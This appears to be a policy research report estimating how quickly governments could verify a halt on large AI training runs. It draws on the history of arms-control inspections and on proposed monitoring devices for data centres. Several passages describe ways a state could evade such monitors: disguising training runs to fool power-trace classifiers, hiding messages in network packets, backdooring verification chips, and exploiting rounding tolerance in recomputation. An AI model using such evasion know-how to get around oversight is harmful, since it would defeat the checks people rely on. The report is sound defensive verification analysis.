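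The reply is fairly convincing for research ideas, which employees carry in their heads, but weaker for a company's full code, trained models and customer data. Spies get part of what they want, late, and can't be sure it is genuine, while an inspector with read-only access to everything could study the whole system methodically. A company can also respond to theft by improving its security, but it could not shut out an inspector its government had agreed to admit. The warhead comparison has a similar weakness, because an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one but would learn how to train a model by reading the training code.

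The country with the better models would also lose more, because it has more to reveal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up the US lead and risk leaking sensitive information. A halt would reduce the immediate value of what inspectors learned, since nobody could legally use it to train a larger model. But if the halt collapsed, the country that had been behind would resume development with its rival's methods.

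Military and intelligence sites are even harder to monitor. AI Frontiers writes about companies, but a rival would worry at least as much about a secret government project. If a country refused access, AI Frontiers suggests that its rival could slow it down anyway with export controls, cyberattacks on training runs or sabotage of key suppliers. These threats might persuade a reluctant government, but they could also start the kind of conflict the agreement was supposed to prevent. The draft treaty takes a softer approach, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues recognize that other countries may find this unfair.

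This dispute accounts for much of the disagreement about lead times. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data center computations today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They deliberately assume that militaries will use AI for secret work and that verification must keep those secrets. AI Frontiers drops that requirement and concludes that governments could start now. Scher and Thiergart write that access can often substitute for technology. Much of the wait for advanced tools therefore comes from the need to keep secrets, and governments frightened enough to give up those secrets could avoid it.

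Inspections may not expose many secrets. An inspector who confirms that chips are present and switched off doesn't need to see code or messages, and learns mainly how many chips there are and how the building is laid out. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle where chips keep running, but negotiators can limit inspectors' access. Under the draft treaty, training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would review the code and data under supervision. The host would log what they looked at, and they could not take away any data or storage devices. These rules would make wholesale copying harder, but inspectors would still remember good ideas they had seen.

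### How many inspectors it would take

AI Frontiers does not say how many inspectors its plan needs. For data centers, a rough estimate is the number of sites times the posts per site times the people needed to staff one post around the clock. Four people working 40 hours each would cover 160 of the 168 hours in a week, and allowing for vacations, illness and training raises the need to about five people per post. Two posts per site would let a US and a Chinese inspector be on duty together at all times.

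Inspecting 500 sites would take 500 × 2 × 5, or 5,000, inspectors. The 500 is a round number within the 2023 range for data centers above 10 MW, though many of those aren't used for AI. Epoch AI's more current count covers 99 AI data centers, which would need 990 inspectors.

That figure is a minimum, because those sites hold only 46% of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. If the other 54% were in sites of the same average size, the world would have about 215 sites and need 2,150 inspectors. The missing sites are probably smaller and therefore more numerous. If they average 29% of the size of the known ones, the total comes to 500 sites.

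Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) counted 1,297 large data centers belonging to the biggest cloud and internet companies, which gives an upper figure for the number of sites to inspect. Many do little AI work, but inspectors might have to visit them to confirm that. Permanent posts at all 1,297 would take nearly 13,000 people.

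The IAEA has only a few hundred inspectors worldwide. The minimum of 990 is several times that number, and 5,000 is more than ten times. The IAEA can manage with so few because it doesn't keep inspectors at every facility around the clock. Staffing two posts that way at each of the 700 facilities it inspects would take 7,000 people.

Two posts may also be too few. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator. At Stargate Abilene, each building draws roughly 147 MW including cooling, so the site's 824 MW of computing equipment needs at least six buildings, and two people could not watch every entrance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, which is not enough to staff even one post day and night.

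Governments can reduce the number of inspectors in two ways. They can concentrate chips in fewer buildings, which the draft treaty allows its technical body to demand, although moving the chips may require new data center space. They can also replace permanent posts with visits. A team of four that inspects two sites a week could cover eight sites in four weeks, so 13 teams, or 52 people, could visit all 99 sites every four weeks. Visiting 500 sites that often would take about 250 people. Visits would suit sites where the chips are off and cameras and seals are in place. Where chips are running, Scher and colleagues think today's technology has too many security holes to rely on remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to stay on site.

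### Recruiting, clearing and training them

No international AI inspectorate exists, so any timetable for building one rests on assumptions. If recruitment takes three months, security clearance six and training three, one after the other, the first class would start work after a year. How soon the rest follow depends on how many recruits the school can train at once. The table assumes that a new class starts every three months and that there are enough recruits to fill it.

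| Sites with permanent posts | Inspectors | Full force with 250 places per class | Full force with 1,000 places per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 (sites Epoch AI covers) | 990 | 21 months | 12 months |
| 215 (all AI compute, if other sites are as large) | 2,150 | 36 months | 18 months |
| 500 (round figure) | 5,000 | 69 months | 24 months |
| 1,297 (large data centers Synergy Research Group counts) | 12,970 | 165 months | 48 months |

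A force of 1,000 to 5,000 inspectors would probably take one to two years to build if governments spend heavily on training. Training them at a small school would add years. Security clearance is the step most likely to run late, because the inspectors' own government must make sure that nobody can recruit them as spies, and the host government will want to reject anyone it suspects of already being one. Each extra month of clearance adds a month to every row of the table.

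A shortage of expertise may limit inspections more than a shortage of people. A careful technician can quickly learn to check serial numbers and seals, but whole-lab inspection needs people who can read training code and recognize a disguised experiment, and most of them work for the companies they would be inspecting. Inspectors sent abroad would also have to read internal messages in Chinese or English, or trust software to translate them.

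The first inspectors could start much sooner than the table suggests if governments borrowed people who already have clearances, such as military engineers and nuclear inspectors. It would make sense to send them to the five largest sites, which together hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of what the world will have at the end of 2026 if sales keep growing at their recent pace. Fifty people could fill two posts at each site.

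For the remaining sites, governments could copy a rule from American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate unless a federal inspector is present. A data center without inspectors would keep its chips switched off until a team arrived, with seals on the equipment and occasional visits in the meantime. Owners would lose computing time if training inspectors took too long, so they would have a strong reason to help speed it up.

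## How long earlier arms-control verification took to start working

Governments have built inspectorates quickly before. The United States had no agency to carry out inspections when it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the Soviet Union in December 1987, but its teams were inspecting Soviet missile bases less than seven months later. An X-ray scanner that the treaty allowed them to use at a missile factory took nearly 28 months.

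The table gives the dates for that treaty and three other agreements. The INF Treaty has two rows because its missile counts and factory monitoring started working at very different times.

| Verification | Agreed | In force | First checks | Working as planned | Preparation beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF: counting missiles | Dec 8, 1987 | June 1, 1988 | July 1, 1988 | Aug 29, 1988 | Over 30 years of US proposals for on-site inspection |
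| INF: factory gate at Votkinsk | Dec 8, 1987 | June 1, 1988 | Early July 1988, by eye | End of March 1990 | Full-scale test gate, requested in 1986 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Jan 13, 1993 | Apr 29, 1997 | June 1, 1997 | By 2002 | Working group from 1980 |
| Iran nuclear agreement | July 14, 2015 | Oct 18, 2015 (adoption) | Inspectors already in Iran | Jan 16, 2016 | Inspections since the 1970s, interim deal from January 2014 |
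| Nuclear test ban: sensor network | Sept 24, 1996 | Not in force | First stations certified in 2000 | Still incomplete | Expert group from 1976 |

### Counting missiles

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the US inspection agency, Reagan ordered the agency's creation on January 15, 1988. Its director took over on February 1, and about 40 officers arrived a week later. Early estimates were that the agency would need up to 400 people and an annual budget of more than $120 million.

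The agency could move this fast because the armed services lent it Russian linguists, former military attachés and officers who had commanded missile units. These recruits trained in mock inspections that spring, while American and Soviet officials met three times, for a week each, to discuss practical questions. On June 1 the two governments exchanged updated lists of every missile site, with coordinates, site diagrams and the number of items at each.

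Inspectors spent July and August checking these lists. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which has posted chapters of the history online, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31. Together they recorded 7,681 items, compared with 7,771 on the two governments' lists. Each side also sent a team to measure randomly chosen missiles and launchers of each type, to give later inspectors reliable dimensions for comparison.

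Inspectors finished the whole count less than nine months after signature. It required people, aircraft and tape measures, and both governments wanted it to succeed. A Coast Guard linguist on the US teams recalled being surprised at how far the Soviets went to show that they were complying.

### The scanner at the factory gate

Monitoring the missile factory at Votkinsk was harder. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and also worked on the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. American inspectors at the gate had to tell which missile was inside a closed railcar. They planned to use CargoScan, a commercial X-ray system that could measure the missile's second stage without anyone opening the canister.

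In January 1988 the inspectors' equipment was still in research, development and acquisition. They arrived in early July and started by patrolling the fence and measuring vehicles by hand. Over the next year they dug trenches for cables, poured concrete and installed cameras, traffic barriers and infrared sensors that measured the outline of passing vehicles. FAS reports that the inspectors were using this equipment by June 1989, but that the US government would not consider the monitoring fully operational without the scanner.

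The scanner took another nine months. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish the building, and the Americans had to ship and test the machine. The governments agreed on detailed rules for it only in December 1989. American engineers installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared it ready.

Soviet officials then raised objections about tape storage, operating procedures and X-ray safety. On March 1 they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar carrying a missile. The railcar sat under guard for eight days before the Soviets moved it out unscanned, and two more railcars followed that day. The Soviets let the Americans look inside the first missile's canister, but according to FAS the US government treated the refusal to allow a scan as a denial of its treaty rights. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant working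 out changes, and the scanner was in use by the end of the month.

Nearly 21 months had passed since the inspectors arrived, most of them spent on construction, shipping, negotiation and approval. The Soviets chose not to install a scanner at the American plant they monitored in Magna, Utah, and their inspectors were watching traffic from their own prefabricated building by mid-October 1988.

### Chemical weapons inspections

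The Chemical Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons and covers much of the world. It opened for signature on January 13, 1993, according to SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), and entered into force more than four years later. Much of that time was spent waiting for countries to ratify it, because it could enter into force only 180 days after the 65th ratification.

A preparatory commission used the time to set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. Member states approved more than 70 decisions at their first conference in May 1997. The commission had already taken most of them, according to Leklem's *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational*. The OPCW began its first inspection on June 1, at a US plant that was destroying chemical weapons. It carried out about 125 inspections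 by the end of 1997 and was on course for another 250 in 1998, according to the Acronym Institute.

In *Russia and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Russian diplomat Kisselev blames the preparatory commission for failing to solve many of the problems left over from the negotiations. Governments were also late with their national declarations, which were due within 30 days of joining. In November 1998, 18 months after the convention entered into force, 34 member states still had not submitted theirs, so inspectors had no declarations from those states to check.

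Commercial chemical plants were the most sensitive sites, since many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. The OPCW increased its inspections of industry in 1998 and by that November had visited more than 100 facilities in 25 countries. Its director-general reported that the inspections had gone largely without incident despite earlier fears. The OPCW later reviewed its work from 1997 to 2002 and concluded that it had become able to plan and conduct the required inspections. This was a self-assessment, and the "by 2002" in the table is a latest date, since the inspectors were doing useful work years earlier.

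### Iran and the nuclear test ban

The 2015 agreement with Iran looks even faster. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions, and six months later the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required first steps. These included removing about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

The IAEA already had an inspection system in Iran before those six months began. Its safeguards agreement with Iran dated from 1974, and under an interim deal its inspectors had been visiting the main enrichment plants daily since early 2014. They knew the buildings and had equipment in place. The case shows how quickly an established inspectorate can take on additional duties in one country, though Iran needed much of the six months to dismantle its own equipment.

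The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is at the slow extreme. Its monitoring network is designed to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations detect explosions through the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and the first stations were certified in 2000, but the network is still unfinished, with roughly nine-tenths of its facilities certified.

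Little of this delay came from the instruments. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) reports that the US laboratory fielded an unattended seismic station in less than 18 months in the late 1970s. A worldwide network requires the same work at hundreds of sites, many of them remote, and each host government has to agree. There has also been less pressure to finish, because the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

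Working sensors were of limited use until researchers also learned what a violation would look like in the data. One theory predicted that high-frequency signals would make explosions easier to distinguish from earthquakes. When Sandia's scientists compared an explosion at the Nevada test site with a nearby earthquake of similar size, they found the opposite. Above 20 hertz, only the earthquake stood out from the background noise.

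An unfinished network can still be useful. The test-ban network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, when many of its stations were still missing. The 30 years since 1996 are therefore a poor estimate of how long governments would have to wait for any benefit. They are also a poor estimate of how fast governments could build a network they urgently wanted.

### Did research done in advance make the INF Treaty possible?

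All four agreements drew on work done before signature, so counting from signature understates the full lead time. Toivanen (2017) studied the INF Treaty for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and found that technical preparation had an important effect, but only after a delay. Researchers had developed the treaty's verification methods before negotiators raised the subject, so the methods were available once the politics changed. The study, *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, adds that verification technology can shape negotiating positions and reassure people at home and abroad.

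The US Defense Nuclear Agency sponsored Baker, Hart and Doherty's *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification* under a 1983 contract. In 1986 the Pentagon urgently requested a full-scale model of a monitored factory gate, and Sandia built one in Albuquerque in three months. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in principle that October, according to FAS, and the United States presented a draft treaty the following March. In April 1988 a Soviet delegation visited Albuquerque and examined a model of the equipment planned for Votkinsk.

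Whether the research made the treaty possible is less clear. The United States had proposed on-site inspections for more than 30 years, and having the technology did not persuade earlier Soviet leaders to accept them. One case also can't show what would have happened without the research. The two governments signed before the X-ray scanner was ready, so a credible plan for building it was evidently enough. The research probably helped most by letting American negotiators ask for specific measures they knew engineers could deliver.

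### Which of these times apply to AI chips

The nine months from signature to a finished missile count are a reasonable guide for large, declared data centers. The INF inspectors had 161 sites to cover, and Epoch AI's list of large AI data centers has 99. There are thousands of times more chips than missiles and launchers, but inspectors can check a random sample in each building. Staffing permanent posts, however, would take many more inspectors than the INF agency's 400 people.

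The nine months did not include time to search for small or hidden sites. Missile bases were large, and both countries had watched them by satellite for years before exchanging lists. The INF count is therefore little help in estimating how long it would take to find undeclared chips in small data centers.

Gate checks also work better for large objects. Sandia's engineers designed their system around large missile parts, such as rocket motors 2 meters across and 9 meters long, because they said nuclear warheads were too small to identify easily. The inspectors at Magna could let most of the 400 to 500 vehicles that left each week pass without a detailed check, because only a few were big enough to hold what they were looking for. AI chips are closer to warheads in size, so a government could staff a data center's gates as quickly as the Americans staffed Votkinsk but would get a weaker check.

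The biggest difference is that AI inspectors may have to establish how a chip is being used. Any SS-20 that still existed after the INF Treaty's deadline was a violation, whatever its owner meant to do with it, but the same AI chip can run a permitted chatbot and then train a banned model. The quick INF missile count is therefore a fair comparison only for a halt that keeps chips switched off.

Chemical plants and uranium enrichment are better comparisons for running chips, because both have permitted and banned uses. A centrifuge can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for a bomb, but the IAEA can measure how enriched the uranium is. Chemical inspectors can test samples for traces of a banned substance. A chip keeps no comparable physical trace of a finished training run, so verifiers would need trusted equipment to record or check the computation.

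CargoScan is the closest INF equivalent to AI monitoring equipment, since it had to distinguish a banned item from a permitted one without fully exposing either. It started working nearly 21 months after gate monitoring began, even though it was a commercial product, served one factory and only had to measure a missile stage of known dimensions. An AI monitoring device would have a harder task at many more sites, so 21 months looks closer to a minimum than a typical time. AI tools could shorten the engineering, but CargoScan's last delay occurred because Soviet officials had not accepted the operating procedures.

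The long waits for the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties apply mainly to agreements among many countries. The United States and China could put a bilateral halt into effect without waiting for 65 ratifications. Monitoring devices would go into buildings that already have electricity, network connections and staff, which many of the test-ban stations lacked. A wider coalition would probably receive some declarations late, as the OPCW did, especially from countries with small governments and few chips.

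A delay would also be more harmful for AI than it was at Votkinsk. The cluster needed for a violation shrinks every year as algorithms improve, whereas missile stages stayed the same size while the Americans waited for their scanner.

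## Monitoring devices fitted to existing data centers

Engineers could attach several kinds of monitoring device to the cables of chips already in use, so a halt that lets companies keep serving existing models would not have to wait for new chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate lead times ranging from under one year to six years for these devices and the facilities that would check their records.

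Baker and colleagues treat network taps and electrical sensors as two separate layers of verification, each of which could eventually verify an agreement on its own. But they expect that states could get around both until engineers solve a list of research problems and build the supporting infrastructure.

### Limiting data flow between groups of chips

Training a large model usually takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Each group of chips processes its own share of the training examples. After every batch, the groups exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model. There is one gradient for each of the model's parameters, so every exchange is about as large as the model. A group that only answers users' questions sends and receives text, which takes up very little space.

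Scher and Thiergart calculate that training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth (data flow per second) as serving it. In training, a group has to send about 810 gigabytes per batch, at 2 bytes per gradient. A batch takes 6.2 seconds, so the group sends about 131 gigabytes per second and receives as much. When 128 H100s serve the model, they read about 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, which comes to 85 kilobytes per second at 17 bits per token.

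A bandwidth limit would use this gap. Chips would sit in "pods" of 128 with fast connections inside each pod, but a pod could exchange only 125 kilobytes per second with anything outside it. Scher and Thiergart chose this figure to leave a margin for training methods that communicate less. If such methods reduced the traffic 10,000-fold, a pod would still need about 13 megabytes per second, roughly 100 times the limit, so training would take about 100 times as long.

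A pod limited to 125 kilobytes per second would also need about 75 days to load the model before it could serve anyone. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that restores the fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the switch's position without seeing any code, data or model. Chips that generate images or video might exceed the limit and need separate supervision.

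A working bandwidth limit would be good evidence that a pod is not part of a conventional large training run, but it would not show which model the pod is serving or what people use it for. That evidence would weaken if training came to need less communication. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may one day spend most of a training run's computing on generating synthetic data, which a bandwidth limit would not prevent. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, already works partly this way. The 125-kilobyte figure is only an illustration, and negotiators would have to revise it as methods changed.

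Scher and Thiergart give the lead time for bandwidth limits as under one year, one to two years, and under two years in different parts of their report. The differences probably depend on how permanent the equipment has to be. Technicians can unplug the fast cables between racks almost immediately, and Scher and Thiergart agree that this would work. A switch that inspectors can trust for years probably requires new hardware, and engineers would have to make sure that each pod has no other connection. Governments can easily reverse the limits, which makes them easier to accept but would also let a country that left the agreement return its data centers to full speed.

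### Recording traffic with network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable so that someone can check it later. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) compares three places to put taps and estimates the cost of each.

| Where the taps sit | What the traffic contains | Cost as a share of the data center |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Users' requests, the model's answers, commands from staff | Under 0.01% |
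| Links to storage | Models and datasets that the chips load, and copies of models that they save | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between chips | Intermediate results of the computation | About 0.2–1.5% |

Taps on the outside links are cheap because little data crosses them. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs (the chips Nvidia sells for AI) generates about 385,000 tokens per second when serving a model. Each token takes up about 250 bytes, including formatting, so the unit sends 0.77 gigabits per second. A site with 200,000 GPUs has just under 800 units and sends about 600 gigabits per second.

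Even if the real traffic were 100 times greater, about 150 processing chips and 300 optical transceivers could handle it. At $5,000 per chip and $450 per transceiver, they would cost $885,000. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, an xAI site with similar equipment, cost $9.3 billion.

Similar devices are already on the market. The German stock exchange uses 60 of them to record and timestamp its network traffic, because financial rules require evidence of every trade. The equipment has worked among traders, who distrust each other and have reasons to hide what they do, but it has not had to withstand a government that owns the building where it is installed.

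Taps inside the data center are harder to build. Chips exchange so much data that Cankaya expects taps on those links to record only random samples. On optical fiber, a passive splitter can send part of the light to a recorder without interrupting the traffic, but engineers have not established whether the weakened signal stays readable on the fastest links. Passive splitters don't work on copper cables, which connect chips within many newer racks. A copper tap would have to read the electrical signal and send it on, and Cankaya expects at least a year of work before manufacturing could start. The makers of switches or signal repeaters would have to cooperate. Optical taps can capture less of the traffic as manufacturers connect more chips by copper.

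The most complete design for the outside links is the gateway by Cankaya and colleagues, which would fingerprint all traffic entering and leaving a cluster. It would sit just inside the point where the data center removes the encryption used on outside networks. The gateway would overwrite the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers generated jointly by both sides. Each side's device would have to commit to its numbers before seeing the other's, so neither could choose the result. The gateway would then release the packets on a fixed schedule and send only the fingerprints to the verifier.

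So far the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Closing that gap looks feasible, because other researchers have built hardware that rewrites packets at 100 gigabits per second. But they assumed that everyone trusted the device's operator, and no one has yet combined that speed with the gateway's protections for two sides that distrust each other.

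### Reading a chip's work from its electric current

A chip's power use follows a different pattern in training than in serving. Sensors can measure this from outside the chip, without access to the code. Scher and Thiergart think a state could fool a classifier that relies only on the general patterns of training and serving. They propose a workload signature instead. An inspector gets temporary access to the code and confirms that a chip is doing permitted work while a sensor records its activity. After that, the inspector relies on the sensor and checks the code again only if the readings differ from the recording or the owner introduces a new kind of work.

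*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the first known test of this idea with an external sensor. A coil clamped to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 measured the current about 200,000 times a second. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of readings from 62 runs of a small language model with 168 million parameters. The detection software learned only from declared work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, and was given no examples of training.

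The software divided the readings into five-second windows and raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows looked unlike the declared work. It flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among serving, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

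That false-alarm rate is excellent for one chip, but at a site with 100,000 chips it would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour, far more than inspectors could investigate. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because the estimate is based on a single alarm and nearly all of the 8.8 hours was idle time. The test day included less than half an hour of text generation, which produced no alarms but was too short to rule out a rate of six an hour.

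The recordings of permitted work may be the weakest part of the method. When Kimpson used a short recording from one day, the software flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. When the recording left out the reading of prompts, the software flagged all such work. Inspectors would notice these constant false alarms, but errors in the recordings can also make the monitor miss training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, repeat them over several sessions and regularly run known training to test the monitor.

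An alarm means only that a chip is doing something its owner did not declare, and harmless scientific computing set off the monitor 99.8% of the time. A data center that serves dozens of models to changing numbers of users would need to record far more kinds of work than Kimpson did, and nobody has measured how long that would take. The experiment also did not include clusters, frontier models or an opponent who studies the monitor and then changes how they disguise the work.

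The last omission is important because two other 2026 studies that Kimpson summarizes found that accuracy dropped sharply against unfamiliar disguises. Both used the usual approach, training a classifier on examples of permitted and prohibited work. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, which also used readings of electrical current, identified training with 97% accuracy in types of model it had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98% across nine types of GPU with data from the chips' own sensors. Against some disguises that the classifiers had not learned, detection fell to 48% in Gargiulo and Kulp's study and 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's. Gargiulo and Kulp restored it to at least 98% by adding another test.

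Scher and Thiergart estimate a lead time of under two years for workload signatures and one to three years for chip-activity sensors. They expect mass production of the sensors alone to take many months or a couple of years. For that estimate, they assumed there were a few million advanced AI chips worldwide, but the world's AI computing power has grown more than tenfold since. Factories would now have to make sensors much faster to finish in the same time.

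### Running a sample of the work again

Someone has to compare the records from taps and sensors with the owner's account of what the chips did. Recomputation does this by rerunning a sample of the declared work on trusted machines and checking whether the results match.

For training, the owner would keep the data, settings, random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices) and copies of the model saved at different stages. A verifier could pick one saved copy, repeat the next short stretch of training and check that the result matches the next saved copy. For a deployed model, the verifier could pick some recorded requests and check that the declared model produces the recorded answers. The trusted machines would need to report only whether each sample matched and obeyed the rules, so the verifier would never see the code or data.

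Random sampling reduces the number of records a verifier has to check, just as it reduces the number of chips inspectors have to check. If an owner has falsified 0.1% of the records, a verifier who checks 3,200 of them has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records the data center produces.

A matching result does not show that the chips did nothing else, so the verifier also has to account for all the computing the site could have done. This is hard because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a training run declared at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the verifier needs to know whether the difference is legitimate.

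Recomputation also requires the same calculation to give the same result each time. AI chips round their numbers, and doing the calculations in a different order can change the rounding and occasionally the model's answer. If the verifier tolerates small differences, a dishonest owner can hide some things within them. Cankaya and colleagues consider this the largest remaining weakness of their gateway.

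Cankaya and colleagues cite research showing that many systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests stay the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes one of its leading models give the same answer however many requests the chips process together, reportedly with little loss of speed.

Scher and Thiergart give recomputation a lead time of one to five years. Owners could start keeping the necessary records in under a year. If taps were fingerprinting the traffic by then, an owner could not later rewrite the records undetected. Verifiers could then check the halt's first months once the trusted machines were ready. They would discover a violation late, possibly after the banned model was in use, but the prospect of a later check would still deter cheating.

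### A data center that both sides trust

The machines that repeat the work may need a data center that one government trusts not to leak its companies' secrets and the other trusts not to approve false records. Scher and Thiergart estimate a lead time of one to six years for such a facility.

Construction is unlikely to take up most of that time. Repeating 0.1% of the work of a 200,000-GPU site at the same speed would need about 200 GPUs, or 25 eight-GPU servers, which would fit in a secure room in an existing building. Building a new site in a neutral country, a possibility Scher and Thiergart mention, would take longer.

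The bigger problem is proving that no supplier has hidden a backdoor in the equipment. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip without adding circuits or changing its layout, so that even an electron microscope could hardly have revealed the change. Arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust. They have succeeded only with extremely simple chips, according to Cankaya, and AI processors are vastly more complex.

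Scher and Thiergart's warning about years of collaboration would seem reasonable if the two countries had to design a trustworthy AI chip together. They also mention quicker options that need more political will, such as limiting how much information can leave the building and having staff live on-site with little outside contact. With those measures, several layers of ordinary security might be enough, even with imperfect chips. This would explain why their range starts at one year.

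### Cankaya's design without shared chips

In the 2026 design, each country relies only on its own machines and uses them to check the other's. Cankaya, who works at the same institute as Scher and Thiergart, recommends this instead of seeking processors that both countries trust.

At least three small clusters would stand in a sealed room inside the data center under inspection. The owner's side, the verifier and a third party would each supply one, with parts from separate supply chains. When the verifier asks about a recorded fingerprint, the owner provides the original data to all three clusters. Each one repeats the computation and checks it against the rules. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and both governments see exactly what comes out. The confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form.

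Even a country's own AI servers may be too complex for it to trust completely. The design therefore puts a small, simple computer in charge of each cluster's powerful AI server. The simple computer sends the server the inputs but withholds the owner's claimed answer, so a compromised server cannot just repeat it. The simple computer then compares the server's answer with the claimed one.

Both sides would still have to trust the parts that control how data moves, mainly fiber splitters and one-way optical links. These parts contain no computer logic. The simplest splitter is two glass fibers fused together, and inspectors could examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory at short notice.

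Cankaya chose the parts for this system with the goal of deploying it in weeks or months, but nobody has shown that a real project could meet that schedule. Most of the components are commercially available, but Cankaya presents the system as a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes. Open questions include how to install and power the taps securely and what to do when the machines produce different results. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a random hardware error. The two governments would need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, and tests would have to establish how often they occur without cheating.

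The design could plausibly avoid years of joint chip development, the part of Scher and Thiergart's estimate that governments could do least to speed up. Officials would still have to jointly approve the optical parts, the guards, the screening rules and the procedure for disputes, and approvals of this kind delayed CargoScan. Planners could reasonably allow a year or two for negotiation and attack testing, some of which could happen while engineers build the first system.

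### What a year's notice could deliver

Scher and Thiergart's ranges are for complete tools, but a government that expects a halt within a year needs to know what it could have working securely by then. The table gives a rough judgment for the main measures.

| Measure | Ready within a year? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Unplugging fast cables between racks | Yes | Whether any other connections remain |
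| Limiting bandwidth between pods | Yes | How little communication future training will need |
| Recomputing a sample of outputs | Probably | How closely the results can match |
| Accounting for nearly all of a site's computing or memory | Probably | No one has demonstrated a robust version |
| Erasing chips' memory regularly | Doubtful | Whether the process reaches all of the memory |

Erasing memory would remove any undeclared model or partial training result from the chips. Cankaya describes a method of filling a server's entire memory with random data and then requesting randomly chosen pieces of it. If the server returns them correctly and fast enough, it has no room for anything else. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its built-in drives would take hours. The operator would then have to reload the permitted model. The engineering firm Amodo Design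 has begun what Cankaya describes as early-stage experiments.

Some of the other entries look more promising. DeepSeek's software suggests that exact recomputation can work in a commercial system, and the same memory test could help establish how much of a server the declared work occupies. Both measures now look feasible at fairly short notice if several teams start immediately. Even after a successful demonstration at one site, much work would remain to equip every large data center.

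### How many devices a site would need

The number of devices depends mostly on where they are fitted. If each server holds eight chips and each rack holds eight servers, a site with 200,000 H100s has 25,000 servers in 3,125 racks. Tapping one cable per server would require 25,000 taps, which a factory making 5,000 a month would take five months to produce. The monthly output is an assumption, since nobody makes these devices for AI verification yet.

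The table repeats the calculation for other devices and scales each result to 250 such sites, which would hold the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026. The figure for the outside links is Cankaya's 150 processing chips, with each chip counted as one device.

| Device | Devices per rack | Devices for one site | Time at 5,000 a month | Devices for 250 sites | Monthly output needed to finish in two years |
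|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taps on the site's outside links | Not per rack | 150 | 1 day | 37,500 | 1,600 |
| Bandwidth limiter for each 128-chip pod | 0.5 | 1,563 | 10 days | 390,000 | 16,000 |
| Tap for each server | 8 | 25,000 | 5 months | 6.25 million | 260,000 |
| Current sensor for each chip | 64 | 200,000 | 40 months | 50 million | 2.1 million |

These totals are probably too high for server taps and sensors. Newer chips each do the work of several H100s, so there are fewer chips to monitor. Even so, one factory could make enough taps for the outside links of every large site in under eight months, while putting a sensor on every chip would take many factories. Sensors are also much simpler to make than taps, so a factory could probably produce more of them each month.

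Installation takes less time than manufacturing if enough technicians are available. At half an hour per tap, 25,000 taps would take 12,500 hours. Fifty technicians working 40 hours a week could finish in just over six weeks while inspectors watched. Work on live cables might interrupt service, so operators would probably want to spread the work over a longer period.

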